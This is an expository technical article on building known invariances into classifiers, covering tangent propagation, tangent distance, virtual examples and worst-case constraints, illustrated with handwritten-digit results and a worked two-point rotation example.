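# Learning with known invariances: tangent propagation, virtual examples and convex worst-case constraints

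## Known transformations and two ways to measure error over them

Learning with known invariances is a part of machine learning that applies when the designer of a classifier knows, before training, that certain changes to an input do not change the right answer. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or an email, to one of several classes. Training fits its adjustable numbers, called weights, to a collection of correctly labeled examples. A handwritten 3 moved one pixel to the left is still a 3, but a classifier that learns from examples alone will treat the two alike only if the collection includes enough 3s in enough positions. Methods for learning with known invariances therefore supply this knowledge directly.

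Many of the experiments use one of two collections of handwritten digits. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which Burges, Cortes and LeCun assembled from data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The older USPS collection, from US mail, has images of 16 by 16 pixels, some of which people cannot read. Chapelle and Schölkopf's *Incorporating Invariances in Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* uses a version with 7,291 training and 2,007 test images.

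The benefit of known transformations depends on the number of training examples. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, tested a simple method that labels a new image according to the most similar stored images. Replacing pixel-by-pixel distance with one that discounts small shifts, rotations, changes of size and a few similar distortions cut the error on the USPS test digits from 5.7 to 2.5 percent, the same as that of two team members who classified the test set by eye. On a NIST mixture with 60,000 training images, the error still fell from 2.4 to 1.1 percent, but three other methods also reached 1.1 percent and a combination of neural networks reached 0.7. Simard and his colleagues concluded that the advantage shrinks as the training set grows, because a good learner can pick up some of the invariance from the data. DeCoste and Schölkopf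 (2002), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, still held that the best possible performance required known invariances, and they reported the lowest MNIST test error published up to then.

### Transformation sets and how far they reach

The transformation set is the collection of changes to an input that the designer declares harmless. *Invariant kernel functions for pattern analysis and machine learning* (Haasdonk and Burkhardt, 2007) defines it as a set of maps from inputs to inputs, including the map that changes nothing, such that every transformed input has the same or a similar meaning as the original. A function f is invariant if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every map t in the set. The set may be finite or infinite, and it need not be a group, in which any two maps combine into another member and every map has a member that undoes it. This matters in practice because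 sets such as rotations of up to 30 degrees are not groups, since two 30-degree rotations combine into a 60-degree rotation.

An image of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 numbers, so it is a point in a 256-dimensional space. As the image rotates, the point moves along a curve, and the tangent vector gives the curve's direction at the original image. If the designer allows horizontal shifts, vertical shifts, rotations and changes of size together, the transformed images form a four-dimensional surface. These surfaces bend a great deal, even for changes that look trivial. Simard and colleagues point out that when an 8 slides upward, some pixels go from white to black and back several times.

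Most invariances hold only near the original input. A 6 rotated by a few degrees is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. The same is true of text. *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, gives the example of a spam filter that should not be fooled when "Viagra" becomes "V1agra". Swapping one character is harmless there, and inserting one usually is too, but the two edits together can produce a different word. Replacing the V with a d and adding an m at the end gives "diagram".

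A classifier that is exactly invariant to small rotations at every point of the input space is also invariant to large ones. If turning any image by one degree left the output unchanged, then repeating the turn 180 times would give a 6 and a 9 the same output. Designers therefore want a weaker property, where the output stays steady around the examples they have but can change somewhere between one class and the next.

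Some invariances also depend on the label. Teo and colleagues note that a mirrored 0 or 8 is still a 0 or an 8, while a mirrored 2 is not a 2. The transformation set can therefore differ from example to example, and *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels*, by Schölkopf, Simard and colleagues, allows this too. A designer can use a label-dependent set during training, when the labels are known, but can't use it to clean up a new image before classification, because whether mirroring is allowed depends on the label, which is still unknown.

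### Linear classifiers, support vectors and kernels

The calculations use a small example with two training points in the plane, (2, 0) with label +1 and its mirror image (−2, 0) with label −1. The designer specifies that rotating a point about the origin by up to 30 degrees in either direction does not change its label. As with the digits, the angle needs a limit because a half turn would move each point onto the other, which has the opposite label.

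A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds the results, usually with a constant called the threshold. The sign of this total, called the score, gives the predicted class. The example has no threshold, so the score of a point x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the point (2, 0) scores 1 and (−2, 0) scores −1, so both are classified correctly. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero.

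Many lines separate two points, and the support vector machine (SVM) is a rule for choosing among them. Among the weights that make label times score at least 1 on every training example, it chooses the shortest weight vector (Burges, 1998, *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*). The lines where the score is +1 and −1 are 2/‖w‖ apart, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This distance is the margin, the width of the empty strip between the classes, and the shortest weights make it widest. In the example, weights (0.5, 0.5) give a margin of 2.83 and weights (0.5, 0) give 4, the full distance between the points, so an SVM trained on these two points alone would choose (0.5, 0). The tilted weights (0.5, 0.5) are a useful test case because they also fit the training data correctly, and their flaw does not affect the loss on the original points.

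Classes in real data can rarely be separated perfectly, so Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, let examples fall short of the required margin, with a penalty. In the common form of the method, the penalty is proportional to the shortfall. This shortfall is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label and f(x) the score. It is zero when an example is correct by a margin of at least 1, between 0 and 1 when the example is correct but too close to the boundary, and above 1 when it is on the wrong side. Training minimises half the squared length of the weights plus a constant times the sum of the hinge losses.

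The solution depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples that lie on the edge of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side. Training again without the other examples would give the same boundary. Support vectors can be a small minority. In one of Cortes and Vapnik's experiments on about 7,300 USPS training images, the ten classifiers (one per digit) had an average of 148 support vectors each.

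That experiment used curved boundaries, which an SVM obtains through a kernel. Training uses the inputs only through their pairwise inner products (multiply matching coordinates and add), so one can replace the inner product with any function that equals an inner product after the inputs are mapped to another space, usually one with more dimensions. Burges's simplest case is K(x, z) = (x·z)² in the plane, which equals the ordinary inner product after each point (x₁, x₂) is mapped to (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). For (1, 2) and (3, 1), the inner product is 5 and its square is 25; mapping the points first and then taking the inner product gives 9 + 12 + 4, also 25. A flat boundary in the three-dimensional space corresponds to a curve in the plane, and the computer never has to construct the extra coordinates. A kernel can also introduce an invariance the designer did not intend. This one maps (2, 0)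 and (−2, 0) to the same point, (4, 0, 0), so no classifier built on it could tell the two training points apart.

A standard kernel has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Cortes and Vapnik's SVM had a 1.1 percent error rate on a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits, and they quote an earlier benchmark study's remark that it would have done as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Burges adds that such scrambling would badly handicap the best neural networks. The designer of an SVM therefore has to supply even the knowledge that a shifted digit is still the same digit.

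### The average and the worst case

Given a set S of transformations, each example has a separate loss value for each transformation in S. Training requires a single number per example, and there are two standard ways to get it. Below, ℓ is the loss, n is the number of examples, and Q is a probability distribution over S.

Average-case objective: (1/n) Σᵢ [ mean of ℓ(f(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over s drawn from Q ]

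Worst-case objective: (1/n) Σᵢ [ maximum of ℓ(f(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over all s in S ]

Both measures take an ordinary average over the training examples and differ only inside the brackets. Three rotations are enough to show the difference for the running example with weights (0.5, 0.5).

| Rotation of (2, 0) | Rotated point | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30° | (1.732, 1) | 1.366 | 0 |
| 0° | (2, 0) | 1.000 | 0 |
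| −30° | (1.732, −1) | 0.366 | 0.634 |

If the three rotations are weighted equally, the average-case loss is 0.211 and the worst-case loss is 0.634. The point (−2, 0) has the same losses because its scores and its label both change sign, so these are also the values for the whole training set. The ordinary loss, without any rotation, is zero.

The average loss depends on how the rotations are weighted, but the worst case does not. If every angle between −30 and +30 degrees is equally likely, the average drops from 0.211 to 0.150 because mild rotations get more weight. The worst case stays at 0.634 because the score rises steadily from −30 to +30 degrees and is therefore always lowest at −30. Since a hinge loss below 1 means a correct answer, a worst case of 0.634 guarantees that the classifier gets every permitted rotation right, though some only narrowly. An average below 1 does not guarantee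 this. If the set is widened to 60 degrees, the rotations −60, 0 and +60 have losses of 1.366, 0 and 0. Their average is only 0.455, but the classifier gets the −60 degree rotation wrong.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) write the two objectives in a common notation. They describe average-case training as accurate but brittle, and worst-case training as robust but conservative, since a few rare changes can determine the whole solution. They propose an objective between the two that ignores the small fraction of changes with the highest loss. In the running example with equally likely angles, leaving out the worst tenth lowers the worst-case figure from 0.634 to 0.493. They mainly consider small disturbances added to a neural network's input, where minimising the worst-case objective is usually called adversarial training, but the objectives have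 the same form for rotations.

The two also differ in how much computation they require. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows that applying a fresh random transformation to each example at each training step is enough to minimise the average, because the resulting update is correct on average. The worst case requires searching through the set of transformations. In the plane the worst transformation is easy to see, but for a deep network, as Robey and colleagues stress, finding it is a hard optimisation problem.

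### Where the knowledge can enter

The most direct option is to build the invariance into the architecture, so that it holds for any weights. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, are by design approximately invariant to shifts, but not to rotations. Chen and colleagues observe that each further kind of symmetry requires a new design. *How to Incorporate Invariance in Neural Networks* (2021) adds that invariant designs often rely on listing every possible transformation, which is largely infeasible when there are infinitely many, as with arbitrary rotations.

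Adding transformed data is easier. The designer makes virtual examples by transforming real ones and keeping their labels, then trains as usual, which amounts to minimising the average-case objective. This requires only a program that can apply the transformation, and it handles limited rotations and label-dependent mirroring without special treatment.

To get the worst-case guarantee, a designer can instead require the classifier to be correct by a margin on every transformation of every training example. For a linear or kernel classifier, this keeps the training problem convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Teo and colleagues build a general loss on that fact. The hard part is then finding transformations that violate the requirement, or handling infinitely many requirements at once.

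Another approach leaves the data unchanged and penalises changes in the output when the input is transformed. In *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, Leen lists this approach with weight sharing and transformed examples as ways to make neural networks invariant, and relates it closely to training on transformed examples when the transformations are small. The penalty can compare the outputs for an input and its transformed copy. If the transformation varies smoothly, the penalty can instead use the slope of the output along the tangent vector, so training needs no transformed copies.

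## Tangent propagation penalises a network's slope along a transformation

The slope penalty comes from a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories and the University of Caen, whose applications included reading zip codes. *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991) describes two drawbacks of training on transformed copies of images. The designer has to choose how far to distort each image and how many copies to make. More importantly, the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds very little information, which makes training slow. *Training system for neural networks*, a patent on the same method by Denker, LeCun and colleagues, adds that larger distortions don't solve this, because the training images then stop resembling the ones the system will have to read. The method instead tells the network directly how its output should respond to a distortion, and gives that information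 its own weight in training.

### Computing a tangent vector

Let s(α, x) be a transformation of the input x that depends smoothly on one number α, such as an angle, and changes nothing when α is zero. The tangent vector is its rate of change at that point:

t(x) = ∂s(α, x)/∂α at α = 0

A program can approximate the tangent vector by rotating the image by a small angle, subtracting the original image pixel by pixel, and dividing by the angle. In the running example, a rotation of one degree (0.01745 radians) takes (2, 0) to (1.9997, 0.0349). Subtracting (2, 0) and dividing by 0.01745 gives (−0.017, 2.000), and smaller angles bring the result closer to the exact tangent vector, (0, 2). This vector points straight up, at right angles to the line from the origin to (2, 0).

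The tangent vector of a digit's image under rotation is itself an image. Each of its pixels holds the rate at which the matching pixel in the original would darken or lighten as the digit begins to turn.

Black-and-white images need smoothing first. Their pixels are all 0 or 1, so a shift of a hundredth of a pixel is undefined until the program fills in values between the pixels. Simard and his colleagues blur the image with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighted average over neighbouring pixels, which turns it into a smooth function of position. The amount of blur also determines how far one can trust the tangent vector. In their 1998 chapter, they report that a standard deviation of one pixel worked best for comparing 16-by-16-pixel digits with tangent vectors. Heavier blurring closed the lower loop of some 5s and made them look like 6s.

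### The penalty and the second pass

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. Early networks typically used an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Let G(x) be the network's output. Its Jacobian, G′(x), is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input coordinate, and multiplying it by a tangent vector gives the rate at which the outputs change as the input starts to move in that direction. Tangent propagation minimises

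E + μ · Σₓ Σᵢ ‖G′(x) tᵢ(x)‖²

where E is the ordinary training error, x runs over the training examples, i runs over the chosen transformations, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

The general version subtracts a desired slope from G′(x) tᵢ(x) before squaring, and invariance is the case where the desired slope is zero. Denker and colleagues suggest using non-zero slopes for a robot arm, since the forces at its joints should change in a known way when the load changes.

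For the running example's linear classifier, the Jacobian is the weight vector. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the slope at (2, 0) is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 per radian. For general weights the slope there is 2w₂, so the penalty is 4w₂², and the penalty at (−2, 0) is the same. It therefore shrinks w₂ towards zero but does not affect w₁, the weight that separates the two classes. Weight decay, which penalises the length of the whole weight vector, would shrink both. Denker and his colleagues object to weight decay because it makes a network less sensitive to every change in the input, including those that turn one letter into another.

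This selectivity depends on the designer choosing the right transformations. *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, lists poor robustness to errors in the prior knowledge as a drawback of tangent propagation. A single μ gives the penalty the same weight on every example, even where the declared invariance does not hold. The notes describe a later method, the explanation-based neural network, which takes its desired slopes from previously trained networks and gives them more weight on examples that those networks explain well.

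The algorithm never has to write out the full Jacobian. It sends the tangent vector through the network alongside the image, and at each layer it computes

image: a = W x, then σ(a)

tangent: γ = W ξ, then σ′(a) · γ

Here W holds the layer's weights, and x and ξ are the layer's inputs in the image pass and the tangent pass. Both passes use the same weights. Where the image pass applies the function σ to a value, the tangent pass multiplies the tangent by the slope of σ at that value. The tangent pass is a linear network, and its final output is exactly G′(x)t(x).

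Suppose a single unit has weights (0.5, 0.5) and a tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. At (2, 0) the weighted sum is 1 and the output is tanh(1) = 0.76. Applying the same weights to the tangent vector (0, 2) also gives 1. The slope of tanh at 1 is 0.42, so the output initially changes at 0.42 × 1 = 0.42 per radian.

Training also requires the effect of each weight on the error and on the penalty. Ordinary backpropagation finds the effect on the error by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Tangent propagation adds a similar backward pass for the penalty and sums the two results for each weight. The passes interact because the propagated tangent depends on σ′(a), and a depends on the image. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving a to a flatter part of σ, and this effect is proportional to the second derivative, σ″(a).

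Each tangent vector requires one extra forward and one extra backward pass per image, so with six transformations, a sweep through the data takes seven times as many passes as in ordinary training. Simard and colleagues recommend using only one tangent vector per image and alternating among them, which made training converge faster than using them all together. The trained network needs no extra computation. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) still describes computation as the method's main drawback, and adds that transformations beyond the basic ones may need additional code for their tangent vectors.

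### Why six vectors cover all the combinations

A designer who allows horizontal and vertical shifts also wants to allow diagonal ones. Using transformed copies to cover every combination of six transformations, with three settings each, takes 729 versions of every image, while tangent propagation needs six vectors per image, one for each transformation.

The justification comes from the theory of Lie groups. A Lie group is a family of transformations, such as all rotations and shifts of the plane, that vary smoothly with a few numbers and can be chained together or undone. When the transformations are very small, chaining them approximately adds their effects. Moving an image right by a small amount a and then up by a small amount b changes it by a·t₁ + b·t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the two tangent vectors, plus an error that shrinks faster than a and b do. Rotating and then shifting an image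 gives a different result from shifting and then rotating it, but the difference is proportional to the product of the two amounts, so it is negligible when both are tiny.

Multiplication by the Jacobian preserves sums:

G′(x)(a·t₁ + b·t₂) = a·G′(x)t₁ + b·G′(x)t₂

If the network has zero slope along t₁ and t₂, it has zero slope along every combination of them. Simard and colleagues use six transformations: the two shifts, rotation, change of size, and two deformations that stretch the image along one axis while squeezing it along another. These generate every linear change of coordinates in the plane, including slanting and rotation about any centre.

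The 1998 chapter adds changes in line thickness to the transformations, which matter for handwriting because people press on a pen with different force. Thickening does not form a Lie group, because how each point moves depends on the image, but it has a usable tangent vector, whose value at each pixel is the steepness of the grey level there.

### Two small experiments

The original paper supports the method with two tests. For the first, Simard and colleagues used 480 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, training on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 of them and keeping 160 for testing. They blurred the images with a standard deviation of half a pixel and computed tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical shifts. The network had two hidden layers, ten outputs and 1,060 adjustable weights. They compared ordinary backpropagation with tangent propagation at each training-set size and presented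 two error curves to illustrate the method's advantages.

This was an easy problem, as a linear classifier could have separated the digits. With 160 test images, each misclassified digit adds 0.6 percentage points of error, so small differences between the curves mean little. The experiment also did not include the obvious alternative, a network trained on shifted copies of the same digits. It can therefore show that knowledge about shifts helps when examples are scarce, but not that a slope penalty is the best way to supply it. It does count in the method's favour that the network's shared weights already gave it some tolerance to shifts, so the penalty was adding to knowledge that the architecture partly contained.

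The second experiment does include transformed copies. The task was to learn a one-variable function with three plateaus, using a network with one input, 20 hidden units and one output. One version trained on nine points spread over the plateaus. The tangent version trained on one point per plateau, with a desired slope of zero at each. Simard and his colleagues tuned the settings of both versions and measured both on the nine points, although the tangent version had trained on only three of them.

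| | Transformed copies | Tangent propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per sweep | 9 | 6 |
| Sweeps until performance was stable | 8,000 | 1,300 |
| Total forward passes | 72,000 | 7,800 |

The total falls by a factor of about nine, which the paper rounds to ten. The paper attributes this to the very large penalty that the tangent version could use. Copies can enforce invariance more strongly only if the points are distorted further, and a large distortion would move them off the plateau.

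This experiment shows that the two approaches can differ greatly in training speed on a problem small enough to tune by hand. It doesn't test the choice of directions, which is the method's main attraction for images, because the input to a function of one variable can move in only one direction. The two objectives are closely related. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) derives the slope penalty as an approximation to the average loss on transformed data.

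The 1991 paper reported at the end that large tests on handwritten zip codes were under way. The chapter published seven years later has no such results. It repeats the same two experiments, and Simard and colleagues acknowledge in it that few others exist. They also warn that the constraint is very strong and that a network without enough capacity will not benefit from it. Between the two publications, Schwenk and Milgram wrote in *Transformation Invariant Autoassociation with Application to Handwritten Character Recognition* that tangent propagation improved learning time and accuracy on small collections, but that nobody knew how well it would work for networks with many shared weights trained on large collections.

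### Tangent distance

Tangent vectors had a much better record in nearest-neighbour classification, the comparison with stored images that did as well as human readers on the USPS digits. Measured pixel by pixel, a thin upright 9 can be further from a thick slanted 9 than a thick slanted 4 is. Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, let each image slide along its own tangent vectors before measuring:

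D(E, P) = minimum over a and b of ‖(E + L_E a) − (P + L_P b)‖

The columns of L_E and L_P are the tangent vectors of the images E and P, and a and b set how far each image moves along them. Because the surfaces are flat, solving a small system of linear equations gives the minimum, whereas a search over the true curved surfaces could get stuck in a poor solution. In the running example, (2, 0) is 1.04 away from its copy rotated by −30 degrees. If (2, 0) can move along its tangent, the vertical line through it, the distance falls to 0.27, while the distance from that line to (−2, 0) is still 4.

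On real digits, the tangent distance between an image and its shifted copy remained very small for shifts of up to two pixels, while ordinary distance grew from the start. Adding line thickness to the transformations lowered the error on the USPS digits from 3.3 to 2.6 percent. In NIST's 1992 competition, which had 59,000 test digits, the method came first among the 25 participants who used the official training data. The overall winner had a larger private collection of training data.

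The classifier needs a lot of memory and computation because it has to store thousands of images and compare each new one with them. Simard and colleagues cut the computation by a factor of about 500 by first using quick, low-resolution distances to discard unlikely candidates. Schwenk and Milgram avoided storing images by training one small network per letter to reproduce examples of that letter, then assigning each new image to the letter whose network reproduced it best. On about 18,000 test letters, replacing ordinary distance with tangent distance in both training and classification reduced the error from 4.7 to 2.6 percent. Nearest neighbours needed all 27,000 stored letters to do as well.

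### The error of the linear forecast

Both methods approximate a curve with a straight line. For the running example with weights (0.5, 0.5), the score after a rotation by α radians is cos α + sin α, and the tangent vector gives the approximation 1 + α.

| Rotation of (2, 0) | Linear forecast | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5° | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.004 |
| −10° | 0.825 | 0.811 | 0.014 |
| −20° | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.053 |
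| −30° | 0.476 | 0.366 | 0.110 |

Doubling the angle makes the gap almost four times as large, because the leading term that the forecast omits is proportional to α². In this example, the forecast also makes the classifier look safer than it is, because it follows the tangent line to (2, −1.047), while the point moves along a circle to (1.732, −1).

The penalty controls only the slope at the training point, so it can be zero even when the score curves away from its value there. With weights (0.5, 0), the slope at (2, 0) is zero and the linear forecast is a score of 1 at every angle. The true score is cos α, which falls to 0.866 at 30 degrees in either direction. The worst-case hinge loss over the permitted rotations is then 0.134, much lower than the 0.634 of the tilted weights, but the penalty is already at its minimum and can't reduce the loss further. Controlling only the local slope is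 partly useful, since invariance to large rotations would confuse 6s with 9s, but the designer cannot specify where the invariance should end. The formula doesn't include the rotation limit, so the penalty is the same whether the limit is 5 degrees or 30.

S-shaped activation functions can make the gap worse. Doubling the weights of the earlier tanh unit to (1, 1) raises the sum at (2, 0) to 2, where tanh is nearly flat, and the slope of the output along the rotation drops by two thirds, from 0.42 to 0.14. Judged by the penalty, the unit has become much more invariant. But a rotation by −30 degrees still lowers its output from 0.96 to 0.62, a fall of 0.34, which is only about a sixth smaller than the fall of 0.41 before the doubling.

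Rectified linear units, which later became a standard choice in deep networks, create a different difficulty. Such a unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, notes that these units have no flat upper end, so a network can reduce its slopes only by shrinking weights or switching units off. Doubling the weights of a rectified unit at (2, 0) doubles its slope from 1 to 2. The second derivative σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so the part of the training signal that moves a sum to a flatter region disappears. According to the same chapter, transformed copies work better with these units because different copies of an image can activate different sets of units.

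A partial remedy is to apply the penalty at transformed inputs as well as the original, as *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does for a network that estimates future reward from images. In the running example, weights (0.5, 0) have a slope of zero at (2, 0) but 0.5 at the copy rotated by −30 degrees, so a penalty there would detect the remaining change. But it would also shrink w₁, which the classifier needs. A linear score has zero slope at both points only if both weights are zero. The method also loses some of its original appeal once the program has to generate rotated inputs.

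Tangent vectors cannot represent discrete changes. Changing "Viagra" to "V1agra" has no derivative because the change cannot be made gradually smaller, as a rotation can. Blurring solved this problem for black-and-white pixels because a slightly blurred 3 is still a 3, but no spelling lies halfway between an i and a 1. Denker and colleagues describe a second version of their method that needs no derivative. It runs two copies of the network with shared weights on two inputs and penalises the difference between their outputs when the designer knows that the outputs should agree. They consider this version simpler to build and less restrictive. Both versions are still in use. *SEAL* (2025), a particle physics method, has one penalty based on slopes along the six basic rotations and changes of velocity in relativity, and another based on the change in output after a random transformation of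 ordinary size. Only the second version works for a spam filter, and the designer has to supply the respelled email.

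## Training on transformed copies and its link to the slope penalty

Programs that produce altered inputs on demand appeared in document reading around 1990. Baird's AT&T patent, *Generation and use of defective images in image analysis*, describes a program that takes a clean printed character and returns damaged versions of it. The program has ten settings, including the blur of the scanner's optics, the character's tilt and width, and the darkness at which a pixel counts as black. It picks a random value for each setting, then rotates, stretches and moves the character's outline. It converts the outline to pixels, blurs them, adds noise and turns the result back into black and white.

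The user chooses the probability distributions, which together serve as Q in the average-case objective. Some are based on measurements. The default spread in the height of characters above the line is twice what Baird found in a sample of 120,054 printed characters. Judging from poor-quality images such as faxes, width typically varies by about 5 percent, but experiments used widths from 85 to 115 percent so that the copies would also cover condensed and expanded fonts. The generated images were used to train classifiers, including one for Tibetan script. Chen and colleagues trace data augmentation, the current name for training on transformed copies, back to this generator.

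### Hints

In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) treats invariance as one kind of hint, which is any property that the designer knows the correct function to have. Each hint needs a way of generating examples and a measure of error on them. For invariance, an example is a pair of inputs x and x′ that should receive the same output, and the error is (f(x) − f(x′))². The same scheme covers other hints, such as the rule that if two credit applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should not get the smaller credit line. The error is then zero unless the network breaks that rule.

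Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the errors on the hints. The program can triple a hint's weight by showing three times as many examples of it, without scaling the individual errors. An adaptive version checks during training which hint the network has learned least well and trains on it next.

An invariant pair needs no label, because the error depends only on whether the two outputs agree. The pair doesn't have to come from the task either. In a popular article, Abu-Mostafa (1995) suggests that a system for recognising trees could learn from pictures of a chair or a face that position and size do not matter. He calls such unlabeled pairs "virtual examples" and uses "duplicate examples" for transformed copies that keep a known label. Most later work uses "virtual example" for the labeled copies.

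Abu-Mostafa's best-known test, in *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* (1994), trained networks to trade the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc, using the previous 21 closing prices. The hint was a symmetry between the two currencies in each pair. If a pattern in the dollar's price against the mark forecasts a rise in the dollar, the same pattern in the mark's price against the dollar should forecast a rise in the mark. Each run trained on 500 days and traded on the next 253. The average annual return after costs was about 5 percent without the hint and 10 percent with it.

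Any extra constraint on a network can reduce overfitting, in which the network learns accidents of the training data. To test whether the hint had a further effect, Abu-Mostafa gave the network random target outputs on the same inputs, and returns stayed close to the level without a hint. Returns were much worse when the hint asserted the opposite of the symmetry. These two controls are more convincing evidence for the hint than the size of the gain. The published error bar is probably too small because it treats the more than 150 runs per currency as independent, although they all traded within the same 32 months.

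A transformation helps only if it gives the learner a new input. Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff (1992), in *3D Object Recognition*, used the left-right symmetry of objects such as faces to obtain extra views of them. The mirror image of a face seen at an angle is a new view, while the mirror image of a frontal view is almost the same picture. Abu-Mostafa mentions that monkeys, too, recognise a face more reliably if they first learn it from an oblique angle.

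*Incorporating Prior Information in Machine Learning by Creating Virtual Examples* (Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio, 1998) demonstrates virtual examples in object and speech recognition. It also shows that in some settings, adding them is mathematically equivalent to adding a penalty to the training objective. Leen had worked out a version of this equivalence for neural networks in 1994, and it connects transformed copies directly to tangent propagation.

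### Splitting the error on transformed copies

Leen's derivation uses the squared error, so each example has a numerical target y, and the loss is (y − f(x))². A transformation s(α, x) changes the input by an amount α, which the designer draws at random. The target stays the same. Two abbreviations make the algebra short:

r = y − f(x), the amount by which the output on the original input falls short of the target

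Δ = f(s(α, x)) − f(x), the change in the output when the input is transformed

The shortfall on the transformed input is then r − Δ. Squaring it and averaging over the examples and the random values of α gives

error on copies = mean of r² + mean of Δ² − 2 · mean of rΔ

The first term is the original squared error. The second penalises any change in the output and has the same form as Abu-Mostafa's error for an invariance hint. Leen describes the third as the correlation between the error in fitting the data and the error in satisfying the invariance. No step involves a derivative, so the formula is exact for large rotations and even for respelled emails.

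In the running example with weights (0.5, 0.5), suppose the target for (2, 0) is 1 and rotations of +30 and −30 degrees are equally likely. The original score is 1, so r is zero. The rotated scores are 1.366 and 0.366, and their squared errors, 0.134 and 0.402, average 0.268. This average comes entirely from the penalty on output change. The point (−2, 0), with target −1, gives the same squared errors.

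The correlation term matters when the original fit is imperfect. With weights (0.4, 0), the score is 0.8 before rotation and 0.693 after it, in either direction. The error on the copies is 0.094, the sum of the original error (0.040), the penalty on output change (0.011) and the correlation term (0.043). The correlation term is positive because the score was already too low and rotation lowers it further. With weights (0.6, 0), the score starts too high, at 1.2, and rotation brings it closer to the target. The correlation term is then −0.064, and the error on the copies is 0.002.

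The term is exactly zero if the function is already invariant, because Δ is then zero everywhere. It is also exactly zero if f(x) equals the average target for each input x. Individual targets may still differ from the output, as when some people read an untidy digit as a 4 and others as a 9. But the values of r for that digit average to zero, and so do the products rΔ, because the transformation is drawn without regard to the label.

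### Small transformations give the tangent penalty

If α is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the change in the output:

Δ ≈ α·f₁ + ½·α²·f₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the first and second derivatives of f(s(α, x)) with respect to α, at α = 0. The first derivative is the slope along the tangent vector, the quantity that tangent propagation penalises. Suppose that α has mean zero and variance σ². Up to terms of order σ², the mean of Δ² is then σ²·f₁². In the mean of rΔ, the part with α averages to zero and leaves ½·σ²·r·f₂. Substituting both gives

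error on copies ≈ mean of r² + σ² · mean of f₁² − σ² · mean of (r·f₂)

If the last term is negligible, this is the tangent propagation objective with strength μ equal to the variance σ² of the transformation parameter. If the designer uses several transformations and draws their parameters so that they are uncorrelated, the weight on each squared slope is the variance of the corresponding parameter.

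For the running example with weights (0.5, 0.5), r is zero and the slope is 1 per radian. Thirty degrees is 0.524 radians, so the variance of the two equally likely rotations is 0.524² = 0.274. The formula therefore predicts an average error of 0.274, while the true value is 0.268.

| Rotation in either direction | Average squared error | Prediction from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.068 | 0.069 |
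| 30° | 0.268 | 0.274 |
| 60° | 1.000 | 1.097 |
| 90° | 2.000 | 2.467 |

The missing terms are of order σ⁴, so doubling a small angle makes the gap about 16 times as large. The gap is 0.0004 at 15 degrees and 0.0062 at 30 degrees.

The designer can also use this result to choose μ. Tangent propagation's formula does not include a rotation limit, but the limit determines the variance. If all angles up to 30 degrees either way are equally likely, the variance is 0.091. With a limit of 5 degrees, it is 0.0025, so the penalty should be 1/36 as strong.

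Leen argues that the last term can be dropped for a network flexible enough to match the average target at every input. Adding the copies moves the best weights by an amount proportional to σ², so the average shortfall for each input at the new minimum is also of order σ². The last term multiplies this shortfall by σ², so it is of order σ⁴. Leen concludes that, to order σ², the same weights minimize both objectives.

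The running example shows that this conclusion is too strong. Training on the two copies rotated by 30 degrees gives weights (0.577, 0), which give a score of exactly 1 on both. Minimising the original error plus the tangent penalty gives (0.5, 0). With 10-degree rotations, the copies give a first weight of 0.508, and the penalty still gives 0.5. The first weights differ by about σ²/4. The dropped term is tiny near the minimum, but it changes with the weights quickly enough to move the minimum. The effect on the error is much smaller. Weights (0.5, 0) have an average squared error of 0.018 on the 30-degree copies, where the best possible is zero. The tangent penalty therefore gives a good estimate of the error that copies add to a well-fitted network, but it predicts the weights learned from those copies less accurately.

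### Random noise as a special case

In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) studies the case where the transformation adds an independent random number to every input coordinate. If the noise has variance η² in each coordinate, the penalty is η² times the sum of the squared slopes along all the coordinates. This penalty belongs to a family of smoothness penalties named after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Leen acknowledges that Bishop's result came first and treats it as a special case.

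For a linear classifier, the second derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact and the penalty is η² times the squared length of the weights. This is weight decay, the unselective penalty that Denker and his colleagues had objected to. In the running example, where the weights are (0.5, 0.5), noise of variance 0.1 adds 0.05 to the average error.

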